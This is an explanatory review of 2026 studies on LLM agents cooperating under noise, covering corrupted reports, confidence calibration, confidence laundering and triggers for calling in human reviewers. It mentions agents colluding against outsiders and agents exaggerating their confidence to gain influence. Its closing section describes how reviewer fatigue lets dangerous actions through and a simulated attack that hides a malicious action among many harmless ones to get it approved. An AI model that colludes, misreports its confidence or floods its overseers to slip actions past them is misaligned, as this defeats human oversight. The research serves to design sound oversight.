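*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents can't rely on what others report. Groups of agents, all copies of one model, played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. An agent that cooperated earned 4 points if enough others did too and nothing otherwise, while an agent that made the safe choice always earned 2. The agents moved one after another and saw the earlier reports.

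The software secretly reversed some agents' choices. It changed both the public report and the move that counted, and had the model write a justification for the reversed choice. The table shows results across seven models for groups of five that needed three cooperators.

| Agents with reversed choices | Groups whose original choices would have succeeded | Groups that actually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
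| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the reversed moves, not from agents becoming less willing to cooperate. The agents did react to what they saw. Their chance of cooperating was about 50 percentage points higher when all the reports they saw showed cooperation than when none did.

The unaffected agents kept trying, and they averaged less than the 2 points they would have earned by always choosing the safe option. They averaged 1.70 points with three of the five agents reversed and 1.44 with four reversed. The prompt told them to help the group reach the best outcome, which may explain why they persisted. In a real system, an agent in this position should stop relying on the reports.

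The software changed reports and moves together, so Liu and colleagues could not measure the effect of false messages alone. Measuring it would require another condition that falsifies the reports but carries out the original moves.

They also compared this fixed reversal with random noise, in which the software chose the affected agents' moves by coin toss. In this test, which used three of the models, groups succeeded in the first round 82 per cent of the time with random moves and 61 per cent with reversed ones. By the third round both rates were 71 per cent. The two conditions differed in the amount of corruption as well as its pattern, because a reversal always changes a move and a coin toss changes it only half the time, so the pattern alone may not explain the first-round gap. The agents also didn't know about the reversals and so could not correct for them. An agent that knew whose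 reports were always reversed could reverse them again to recover the originals, which is impossible with a coin toss.

### Recovery in a network

Some institutions govern how agents learn from one another instead of what they pay or say. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà combined a language model's advice with fixed rules for learning. Forty agents in a network played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 50 steps. After every step, each agent adjusted its probability of cooperating, giving a weight of 40 per cent to imitating neighbours that earned more, 35 per cent to its own payoff and 25 per cent to the model's advice.

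At step 30, the software set that probability to zero for six agents. Cooperation had averaged 68 per cent over the previous five steps. It fell to 45 per cent by step 34 and rose to 63 per cent at step 38. De Curtò and de Zarzà count this as recovery within eight steps.

Cooperation did not fully return to its earlier level, however, and averaged about 60 per cent over the last ten steps. The recovery time of eight steps is also unstable. Cooperation fluctuated by about eight percentage points from step to step, and a run with the same settings, reported in a comparison of network sizes, recovered after one step. With 80 agents, cooperation did not recover before the run ended. In a network with a few highly connected agents, cooperation reached the recovery level after one step and then fell to 46 per cent.

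When the model's advice alone determined how agents adjusted, the shock reduced cooperation only from 55 to 50 per cent, and it then recovered to about 53. De Curtò and de Zarzà regard this lack of response as a weakness. By the measure of fragility used here, these agents were more robust, although they had less cooperation to lose. Over ten repetitions, the two kinds of population ended with almost the same cooperation, 61 and 60 per cent, so the learning rules made behaviour more responsive without clearly improving the final result.

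The software picked the six agents at random, although De Curtò and de Zarzà call the shock adversarial. A planned attack would target the best-connected agents and strike when cooperation was weakest, so recovery from this shock is no evidence that the agents could resist one. It is also limited evidence about ordinary noise, which doesn't stop after one step. De Curtò and de Zarzà report that repeated shocks did more damage than one large shock, and that populations stopped recovering when the share of agents affected passed a threshold somewhere between 15 and 30 per cent.

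### Agreements that harm outsiders

An institution that protects cooperation from noise also protects harmful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate with each other while disregarding everyone else, for example by colluding. The contract calculations would be the same if R were each firm's share of a monopoly profit and T the profit from secretly undercutting the cartel price.

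Noise gives customers some protection, because random demand disrupts cartels in the models of Rotemberg and Saloner and of Green and Porter. A contract that adjusts to demand, or a mediator that sets every firm's price, would remove that protection. Even cooperation between the two purchasing agents might be a concern, because buyers who agree to limit their orders can hold down the price the supplier receives.

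Before making an agreement more robust, its designers therefore need to count the gains and losses of people who did not sign it. An authority with access to the order log could check whether the firms were sharing scarce parts or restricting orders in months when the supplier had plenty.

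## Can an agent tell from its own confidence when to doubt its judgement?

Without contracts or shared logs, a purchasing agent that sees only its own invoices has to judge each month whether a poor result came from its partner or from bad luck. It would make fewer mistakes if it could tell when its evidence or reasoning was too weak to justify retaliating. In recent tests on agents, several measures of a language model's confidence gave some warning of failure, but a measure that worked for one model and task often failed for another.

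After a bad month, the agent doesn't know whether next month's lorries will be late, whether its partner has changed strategy, or whether its own reasoning was right. It can settle the last two questions with more evidence, since it can learn more about the partner from further invoices and may find a misread figure by redoing the calculation. It can also learn how often lorries are late, but it can't learn whether a particular lorry will be late, however much evidence it has.

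### How much should one bad month change?

Take the agents from the earlier example of false alarms. A low payoff has probability 0.841 if the partner is stockpiling and 0.159 if it isn't. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the partner has turned to stockpiling for good. After one low payoff, Bayes' rule raises this to

(0.05 × 0.841)/(0.05 × 0.841 + 0.95 × 0.159) = 0.22.

Each further low payoff multiplies the odds of defection by 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3, so the agent's belief that its partner is defecting rises to 60 per cent after two in a row and 89 per cent after three. An agent that retaliates after the first low payoff punishes a cooperating partner 78 per cent of the time, and one that waits for the second still does so 40 per cent of the time. A normal payoff divides the odds by the same 5.3, so a low payoff followed by a normal one leaves the belief at 5 per cent.

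The agent can do better by considering how low the payoff was. With the payoffs used in that example (an average of 3 or 0, and a standard deviation of 1.5), a payoff of x multiplies the odds of defection by e^(2 − 4x/3). A payoff of 1.4, just below the cut-off of 1.5, raises the agent's belief in defection only from 5 to 6 per cent, whereas a payoff of −1 raises it to 60 per cent. An agent that records both months only as "low" loses this information.

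All these figures assume that bad luck in one month is independent of bad luck in the next. A port strike that lasts three months breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, the first month's luck, good or bad, repeats in the next two. The three low payoffs are then one piece of evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.22 instead of rising to 0.89.

A more careful agent would treat a lasting disruption as a separate explanation. If disruption has the same 5 per cent starting probability as defection and causes low payoffs just as often, each has a probability of 47 per cent after three low payoffs. Further low payoffs cannot help the agent tell them apart, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a notice from the supplier or another customer's results.

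Suppose that the agent is back at a belief of 0.22. How much of its uncertainty about next month's payoff would disappear if it knew its partner's strategy? Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula for separating chance from missing knowledge. Let y be the next result and θ the thing the agent doesn't know, here the partner's strategy. Then

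H(E[p(y | θ)]) = E[H(p(y | θ))] + I(y; θ).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin, and E is an average over the agent's beliefs about θ. The left side is the agent's total uncertainty about its next payoff. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew θ, and the second is the amount that knowing θ would remove. Here the total is 0.89 bits, of which 0.63 come from chance and 0.26 from not knowing the partner's strategy, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if the agent could see every order.

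The formula is much harder to apply to a language model's own reasoning, because it requires a range of plausible models with a probability for each, and a deployed model has a single set of parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that treating this one model as the only possibility makes the last term zero, so all of the model's uncertainty is attributed to chance.

### What a model believes about its opponent

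A model can play well while misjudging its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model facing an opponent that moved at random identified it with an accuracy of only 0.26, but played the best move with probability 0.87. Defecting is the best reply to random moves, and the model preferred to defect when it was unsure. Identifying the opponent correctly matters most when the best reply is to cooperate.

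Over time, games against tit-for-tat split into those where the model recognised its opponent and those where it didn't. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. Those rounds contain no evidence for that conclusion, because both strategies answer a defection with a defection, and the model's own defections were causing its opponent's.

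An agent in this position can learn more by cooperating once. At the standard payoffs, it scores 1 point less in that round by doing so. Tit-for-tat will then cooperate in the next round, but a constant defector won't. If orders are sometimes carried out wrongly, the agent may need to repeat the test.

### Ways to measure confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers usually sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

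ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |aₘ − cₘ|.

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in group m, aₘ is the share of those that were right, and cₘ is their average confidence. An error of zero is best.

A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell when to doubt its judgement. If 5 per cent of partners defect, an agent that always reports 95 per cent confidence that its partner is cooperating is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the defectors. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that failures tended to receive more confidence than successes.

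There are three main ways to obtain a score for a single answer.

| Method | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the L pieces of text in the answer, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, or take the L-th root of that product so that long answers don't score lower simply for being long |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely it is to be right |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question m more times and calculate the share of answers that match the original |

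Token probabilities can mislead a purchasing agent. They measure how strongly the model favours particular words, and are a poor guide to how confident it is that its partner defected. A model that follows tit-for-tat might give "stockpile" a probability of 0.99 after a bad month, although it should be only 22 per cent sure that its partner defected.

Agreement among a model's samples has a similar problem. Pal and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperating in 41 of 50 opening moves, which shows how consistent the model is but not whether cooperating was wise. If training has made a model too quick to suspect others, all its samples may make the same false accusation.

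An agent that acts over many months also needs a score for the whole sequence. Multiplying the scores for each step seems natural, but it is correct only if mistakes at different steps are independent. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the probability that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two successes. If an agent judges its partner correctly 80 per cent of the time in each of two months, the simple product is 0.64. With a correlation of 0.5, the true figure is 0.72, because an agent that was right the first time is more likely to be right again. Overconfidence at each step has the opposite effect. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time but reports 95 per cent will put its chance of ten correct judgements in a row at 60 per cent. With independent mistakes, the true chance is 35 per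 cent.

Another approach is to repeat the whole task and compare the runs. One measure Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* is the overlap between the set of action types in the original run, S, and the set in a repeat, S′. They calculated it as |S ∩ S′|/|S ∪ S′| and averaged it over the repeats. For example, a run that checks prices and places an order would score 2/3 against one that also sends a message.

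### How well the scores predict failure

Bouchard and Chauhan tested these methods on five models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. The agents used software tools over several turns, in a general test of tool use and in simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the agent completed its task. Bouchard and Chauhan took the best-scoring version of each method for each of the 20 combinations of model and task set. The average column is the mean of those scores.

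| Method | Extra runs of the task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Similar actions in repeated runs | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Consistent final messages in repeated runs | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, as judged by a second model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

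These averages overstate how well methods with several versions would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose a version before knowing which one works. Token probabilities had the most versions in the comparison and still came second to last. The choice of version also made a large difference. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging the token score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228. Across all the token scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tried, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5.

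Comparing repeated runs did not work when a model made the same mistakes every time. GPT-4o mini completed only 11 per cent of the telecoms tasks, so the second model was mostly comparing one failure with another, and the AUROC fell to 0.342.

A purchasing agent also can't replay three months of business with the same partner to see whether it would reach the same result, so it can only ask itself several times what to do next. When Bouchard and Chauhan tested this more limited sampling with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588. They calculated their main scores after each run finished, and didn't test whether acting on a score during a run would have prevented any failures.

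Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step of a run to estimate their chance of eventually succeeding. In one test, agents had up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents. In another, they had up to 50 steps to carry out each simulated household task from ALFWorld. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates with those of a simple rule based only on how many steps had passed.

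| Task and model | Success rate | Calibration error of the agent's estimate | AUROC of the agent's estimate | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the number of steps in a run predicted success much better than the agent's stated confidence, because failing runs tended to last longer. Llama's confidence was misleading, since it was usually higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the agent's confidence predicted success slightly better than the step count, but the difference could be due to chance.

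Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered 72 per cent of the same HotpotQA questions correctly but was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. Its confidence estimates were still better than the step count at ranking successes above failures, but the step count was no better than guessing for this model.

Average errors can also hide the point in a run at which confidence goes wrong. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. All the models were more overconfident late in a run, when a warning would be most useful, than early on. Few runs lasted six steps, and most of those were going badly, so the model was overconfident partly because it didn't take the length of the run into account.

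On ALFWorld, the agents did not notice their mistakes as they made them. In runs that contained a mistake, they were on average about 85 per cent confident in their action at the first wrong step, and only 8 to 10 per cent of those runs succeeded.

Adjusting a model's confidence estimates to match its past results can correct their average without making them informative about individual cases. When Lin and colleagues did this for Llama on ALFWorld, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but the AUROC rose only to 0.498, where 0.5 is chance. The adjusted estimates were nearly the same for every case, like those of the purchasing agent that always reports 95 per cent.

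### When several agents agree

A firm might ask several copies of a model whether its partner has defected. If their mistakes are independent, each opinion counts as separate evidence. In the formula that Lin and colleagues give, the log-odds after m votes are

log(prior odds) + Σ log[Pr(vⱼ | true)/Pr(vⱼ | false)],

where vⱼ is the vote of agent j. Suppose that three agents all say that the partner has defected, and that each is right 80 per cent of the time whatever the truth. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from a 5 per cent chance of defection, three independent votes raise the belief to 77 per cent. If the three always make the same mistakes, they count as one vote, and the belief rises only to 17 per cent.

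Copies of one model share their training, and here they would also read the same invoices. If they discuss the case first, one confident early message may persuade the rest. Lin and colleagues describe a method that checks whether each agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, estimate the reliability of a whole group from the token probabilities of all its messages. Each agent has a confidence score c, the logarithm of the probability of its text, so scores are negative and those closer to zero mean more confidence. When an agent revises its answer after reading others, its updated score is

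(1 − w) × previous updated score + w × score of the revised answer.

The weight w is larger when the agents it has read were more confident than it was:

w = 1 − average of σ((c_peer − c_own)/c_own),

where both scores are the updated ones from the previous round, the average covers all the peers it has read, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose that an agent had a score of −10 and its revised answer scores −4. If it had read a peer with a score of −5, w is 0.62 and its updated score is −6.3. If the peer's score was −20, w is 0.27 and the updated score is only −8.4, because the agent's new confidence came from a less reliable source. The group's uncertainty is the average of these updated scores over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed.

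Li and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions in general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and programming, with agents that read one another's answers and revised their own. Their method's average AUROC was 0.749 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.740 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.630 and 0.649 for the best existing methods, which were applied to the group's final answer. Most of the improvement came from using the whole conversation instead of only the final answer. Weighting by peers' confidence added 0.046 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.025 with GPT-4o mini.

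The method assumes that the agents are working together. It also needs their token probabilities, which competing firms are unlikely to share. If the agents reported their confidence instead, a firm could gain influence by having its agent exaggerate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agents that misreport their confidence, and that the method can't detect an error that every agent makes with confidence.

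### How doubt disappears between agents

Even a well-calibrated agent may leave out its uncertainty when it reports to another agent. Suppose that one agent reads the firm's invoices and a second places its orders. After two bad months, the first puts the chance that the partner has defected at 60 per cent but reports, "The partner has defected." The second takes this as certain, so Bayes' rule can never lower its belief, whatever the partner does next. If it had received the probability instead, one normal month would have lowered its belief to 22 per cent.

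An agent may be sure of its choice or may have picked between two nearly equal options, but the order or message it passes on looks the same. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering. The next agent can look for signs of trouble in what it receives, but it can't recover the alternatives the first agent considered.

They tested what a message would have to contain to preserve this information. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered HotpotQA questions several times, and they treated it as uncertain when its answers varied widely in meaning. They tried to recover this uncertainty from the answer alone, a single score, a description in words, and the model's internal activations. The activations worked best. In a separate comparison across several models, agents that received some signal of uncertainty were less overconfident about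 what they had been told.

The experiment measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, so a model that repeated the same mistake would count as certain. Two firms' agents also couldn't easily exchange internal activations, because this requires access to each other's models and some compatibility between them. Purchasing agents could instead send each other the probability, the months of evidence behind it and the other explanations that are still possible.

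Very simple labels would lose much of this. In a prompt from *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a reviewing agent checks a teammate's solution to a maths problem and marks its own answer as high confidence if it is more likely right than not, and low confidence otherwise. Under this rule, the purchasing agent's beliefs of 0.60 after two bad months and 0.89 after three would both count as high confidence.

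Lin and colleagues warn that even a single agent may save an uncertain guess in its notes and later retrieve it as a fact. The lessons that the GPT-4 agents stored in the shared orchard carried this risk.

### Judging a partner is a different task

Lin, Bouchard, Li and their colleagues tested whether confidence predicted success at tasks that software could mark, and Shi and colleagues used the same kind of questions. None of these tests involved a social dilemma. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) is closer to the purchasing agents' problem because it applies the distinction between chance and missing knowledge to social dilemmas in which moves can go wrong. It reports rates of mutual cooperation at different error rates, in self-play and against tit-for-tat. But cooperation rates depend on the agent's whole strategy, so they don't by themselves show whether its confidence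 was justified. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* compares a model's beliefs with its opponent's true strategy, and its results suggest that a model can be wrong about a partner in a consistent direction.

Good results on maths or customer service therefore don't show that an agent will know when it has misjudged a partner. Unlike a wrong answer in maths, a false accusation can become true. If an agent wrongly concludes that its partner has defected and retaliates, the partner may defect in response, and the records will then seem to confirm the original judgement. Calibrating the agent on such records would make it more confident in its accusations. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any action that depends on the confidence score while testing the score, or correcting for the action's effect on the data.

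Defection may also be much rarer than failure was in these tests, where agents often failed a third of their tasks or more. Suppose a confidence score flags 70 per cent of an agent's wrong judgements and 30 per cent of its right ones. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, about as good as the best average in Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison. If half of the agent's judgements are wrong, 70 per cent of the flags will be justified. If only 5 per cent are wrong, just 11 per cent of the flags will be justified, and the score will still miss 30 per cent of the agent's mistakes.

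## When should a person be called in?

A purchasing agent that can't tell whether a supplier has defected could pass the decision to an employee, who might ring the supplier and find out. An intervention trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for when to do this. Involving an employee takes up their time and delays the decision, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough bad judgements.

### A trigger based on costs

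Suppose that retaliating against a cooperating partner costs the agent 4 points, forgiving a partner that has defected costs 2, and asking a person who can find out the truth costs 1. Let q now be the agent's belief that its partner has defected. The expected loss is 4(1 − q) from retaliating, 2q from forgiving and 1 from asking. Asking is better than forgiving when 2q > 1 and better than retaliating when 4(1 − q) > 1, so the agent should ask only when

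0.5 < q < 0.75.

In the earlier example of low payoffs, the agent's belief started at 0.05 and rose with each bad month in a row.

| Bad months in a row | Belief q | Loss from retaliating | Loss from forgiving | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 3.12 | 0.44 | 1 | Forgive |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 1 | Retaliate |

Even after two bad months, asking saves only 0.2 points compared with forgiving, so a slightly slower or less reliable person may not be worth calling. Let c be the cost of asking, including any losses while the agent waits, and let e be the chance that the person gives the wrong answer. An agent that follows the answer expects to lose c + e(4 − 2q), and asking pays when

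(c + 4e)/(2 + 2e) < q < (4 − c − 4e)/(4 − 2e).

| Cost of asking | Chance of a wrong answer | Beliefs at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.57 to 0.72 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| 1.2 | 5% | None |

The range also depends on how much future cooperation is worth. If the supplier may soon fail, wrongly ending cooperation might lose 2 points instead of 4. The upper limit then falls to 0.5, and the agent should never ask.

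Sometimes the agent does better by waiting. After two bad months, one more month will move its belief to either 0.22 or 0.89, and the best choice then loses about 0.45 points on average. So waiting is better than asking a person if the extra month itself loses less than about 0.55 points.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a similar rule for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. If the only alternative is to finish the task itself, the small model should hand over when its chance of success is below

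a − γ/L + mκ/L,

where a is the larger model's accuracy, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, m the number of steps left and κ the cost of each step. If handing over costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the threshold at the last step is 0.75 for a helper that is right 95 per cent of the time and 0.50 for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. Shaikh shows that the best rule also counts the value of evidence from further steps. In a first test on coding tasks, handing over partway through an answer worked better than checking finished answers at the same cost. That test used a constant threshold, so it did not try out the rule that allows for waiting.

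### Do models ask at the right time?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight models chose to pass a decision to a person. It assumes a loss of c_l from escalating and c_w from acting on a wrong answer, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c_l/c_w. Applying this rule to each kind of mistake gives the purchasing agent's range. The agent needs to be 75 per cent sure before it retaliates but only 50 per cent sure before it forgives.

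The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The fifth task was to say whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The prompt usually gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for the case at hand, such as 91 per cent. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

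All the models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied widely. It was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 56 for Qwen3.5-9B, 81 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91 for GPT-5-nano. By the same estimate, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced one model with another could greatly change how often its staff were called without changing any instructions.

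DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75 per cent. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 per cent. Letting the model reason at length made no difference alone, but combining it with the stated costs raised the share to 79 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved from 65 to 87 per cent with both changes.

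Training on worked examples that calculated the expected cost worked better still. Qwen3.5-9B then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not part of its training. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to multiply and compare, which ordinary software could also do. When the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. It then chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time overall, and between 48 and 68 per cent of the time when a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. A purchasing agent has no such figure in its prompt, so this training would not solve its main problem, estimating q.

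### Predicting a failure does not show that help will work

An intervention can also spoil a decision that would have turned out well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention raises the success rate only when pr > (1 − p)d, or

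p > d/(r + d).

A model trained to predict failures reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, while GLM-4.7 never lost more than 4 points. Intervention helped on the household tasks in ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed 89 per cent of the time in a pilot test. It turned 12 per cent of failures into successes and 56 per cent of successes into failures, so it could improve the overall success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82 per cent of the time.

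Wrong judgements may be much rarer among the purchasing agents. Suppose that 5 per cent of their judgements are wrong and that the confidence score, as in the earlier example, flags 70 per cent of wrong judgements and 30 per cent of right ones. Even if the person corrects every flagged mistake, calling them in reduces the number of errors only if they wrongly change fewer than about 12 per cent of the right judgements they review.

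Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, directly measured where in a run help works. They recorded 1,864 runs by two models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated phone apps. They then restarted each run from every step except the last with each of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, the next action from a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

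On the app tasks, the models' uncertainty predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but it was a poor guide to where help would work. Across the steps of a run, even the best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of advice from past failures. Measures that were good at spotting failing runs tended to be no better, or worse, at finding the right step. The first mistake was not the best place to step in either, because in runs that could be saved it usually came in the last third, while help worked best in the middle.

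Help at a random step lowered the scores of successful runs on the app tasks by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this loss comes from restarting, because some successful runs would fail if repeated without help. Li and colleagues therefore trained a trigger on the measured benefit of helping at each step and limited the share of successful runs it could interrupt. The trigger improved results in all 12 tests, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Giving help in every run, by contrast, lowered one model's success rate on the app tasks by 9.9 points. Building such a trigger for purchasing agents would require replaying months of business with and without a phone call, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real partner.

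A score may also identify hard tasks without showing which attempts are failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that confusing difficulty with failure can make a predictor look more useful for intervention than it is. In a volatile market, a score that tracks only difficulty might flag every month. That could be a reason not to use an agent there, but the employee still wouldn't know which judgement to check.

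### What should set off the alarm?

A firm could also use triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it fires in the examples below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain judgement | Ambiguous evidence, confused reasoning | Confident mistakes | After two bad months |
| Fall in group cooperation | Feuds, whatever started them | Groups that never cooperated, overuse by agents that all take equal shares | Two to five months into a feud |
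| Low resource level | Overuse and sudden losses | Feuds that leave the stock intact, agents that starve by taking too little | After one or two harvests |
| Change in the environment | Strikes, surcharges and other shocks | Errors and defections when conditions are steady | At once if announced, otherwise after about four months |

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested a confidence trigger in the fishing game from GovSim. Software estimated the group's chance of success from how uncertain a model was when it named amounts of fish. If the estimate fell too low, the software erased the agents' last discussion and had them talk again, at most once per game. With Qwen-1.5-110B, 55 per cent of 20 groups survived the full year, compared with 35 per cent without the trigger, a difference that could be due to chance. Barbi and colleagues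 also reviewed 50 alarms from a detective game and found no clear problem behind about a quarter of them. The reset was automatic, so the experiment did not test human judgement.

A trigger based on group cooperation needs a log of moves and an averaging period. Suppose it fires when cooperation falls below 80 per cent. Two tit-for-tat agents in a feud produce one defection a month between them, so the trigger fires in the second month of the feud with a four-month average and in the fifth with a ten-month average. The shorter average causes more false alarms. If 5 per cent of moves go wrong but neither agent retaliates, about 6 per cent of four-month periods would set off the trigger, compared with 0.3 per cent of ten-month periods.

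For a shared resource, the alarm level determines how much harvest the agents must give up while the resource recovers. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, the fish left after each harvest double up to that limit, and the agents take 60 tons a round. An alarm set at 50 tons fires after the first harvest, when 40 tons are left. These grow to 80, so the agents can take 30 tons and still let the lake refill. An alarm set at 25 tons fires a round later, when only 20 tons are left, and the agents must then skip a whole harvest before they can take 30 tons. The person called in also needs a record of catches, because neither alarm shows whether a shock or overfishing is to blame.

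An unannounced change in the environment is hard to detect from payoffs alone. A standard statistical test, set to give one false alarm every 100 months on average, would take about four months to detect the earlier surcharge of 2 points. By then, an agent with a 63 per cent chance of retaliating each month would almost certainly have done so. A notice from the supplier avoids both this delay and the false alarms that a partner's defection can cause in a test based on payoffs.

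There appears to be no published experiment comparing these triggers on language-model agents under random noise.

### What the person can do

When the alarm goes off, the person can pause play by holding both firms' next orders. If the person holds only one firm's order, the other firm could stockpile. In a shared fishery, a pause lets the stock regrow, but agents that need fish every round can't stop fishing for long without savings.

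During the pause, the person can check for a shock by asking the supplier or other customers what happened. If a strike caused the losses, both agents need that information, because an agent that still attributes the losses to its partner may retaliate. An employee of one firm has no authority over the other firm's agent, so the firms should agree beforehand on who can notify each agent.

The person can also end a feud. If two tit-for-tat agents are taking turns defecting, the person only has to override the next defection, but if both are defecting at once, the person has to make both cooperate in the same month. Two win-stay lose-shift agents may recover before the person responds.

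Resetting language-model agents also means dealing with the history in their prompts, or they may start retaliating again over old defections. Barbi and colleagues erased the last discussion, but erasing a purchasing record could hide a real defection. The person could instead mark the faulty order as an error and leave it in the record.

If the same problem keeps causing alarms, the person can change the agreement. For example, a contract that adjusts its payments in a shortage would remove the temptation to stockpile without anyone having to step in each time.

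### Too many calls

When most of an agent's judgements are right, most of its alarms will be false, and these can overwhelm reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends considering reviewers' capacity when setting the threshold and sending them only selected cases.

Sending a reviewer more cases can let more mistakes through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then became less reliable by 2 percentage points with each further review. When the reviewer checked all 125 actions proposed by an agent, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer checked 64 per cent of the actions and software approved the rest. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real reviewers.

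When a port strike hits 40 customers at once, all their agents may ask for help in the same month. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers should check fewer cases when the queue is long, because time spent on one delays the rest. For the purchasing agent, a longer queue raises c and narrows the range of beliefs in which asking is worthwhile. But if the same supplier serves all 40 customers, one enquiry could answer all of them. Split 40 ways, a c of 1 point becomes 0.025, and asking is worthwhile at almost any belief. Calls that arrive together should therefore be grouped by likely cause before anyone handles them individually.

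A partner might also provoke alarms deliberately, to waste the other firm's time or to wear out its reviewer before defecting. Turan simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When software escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

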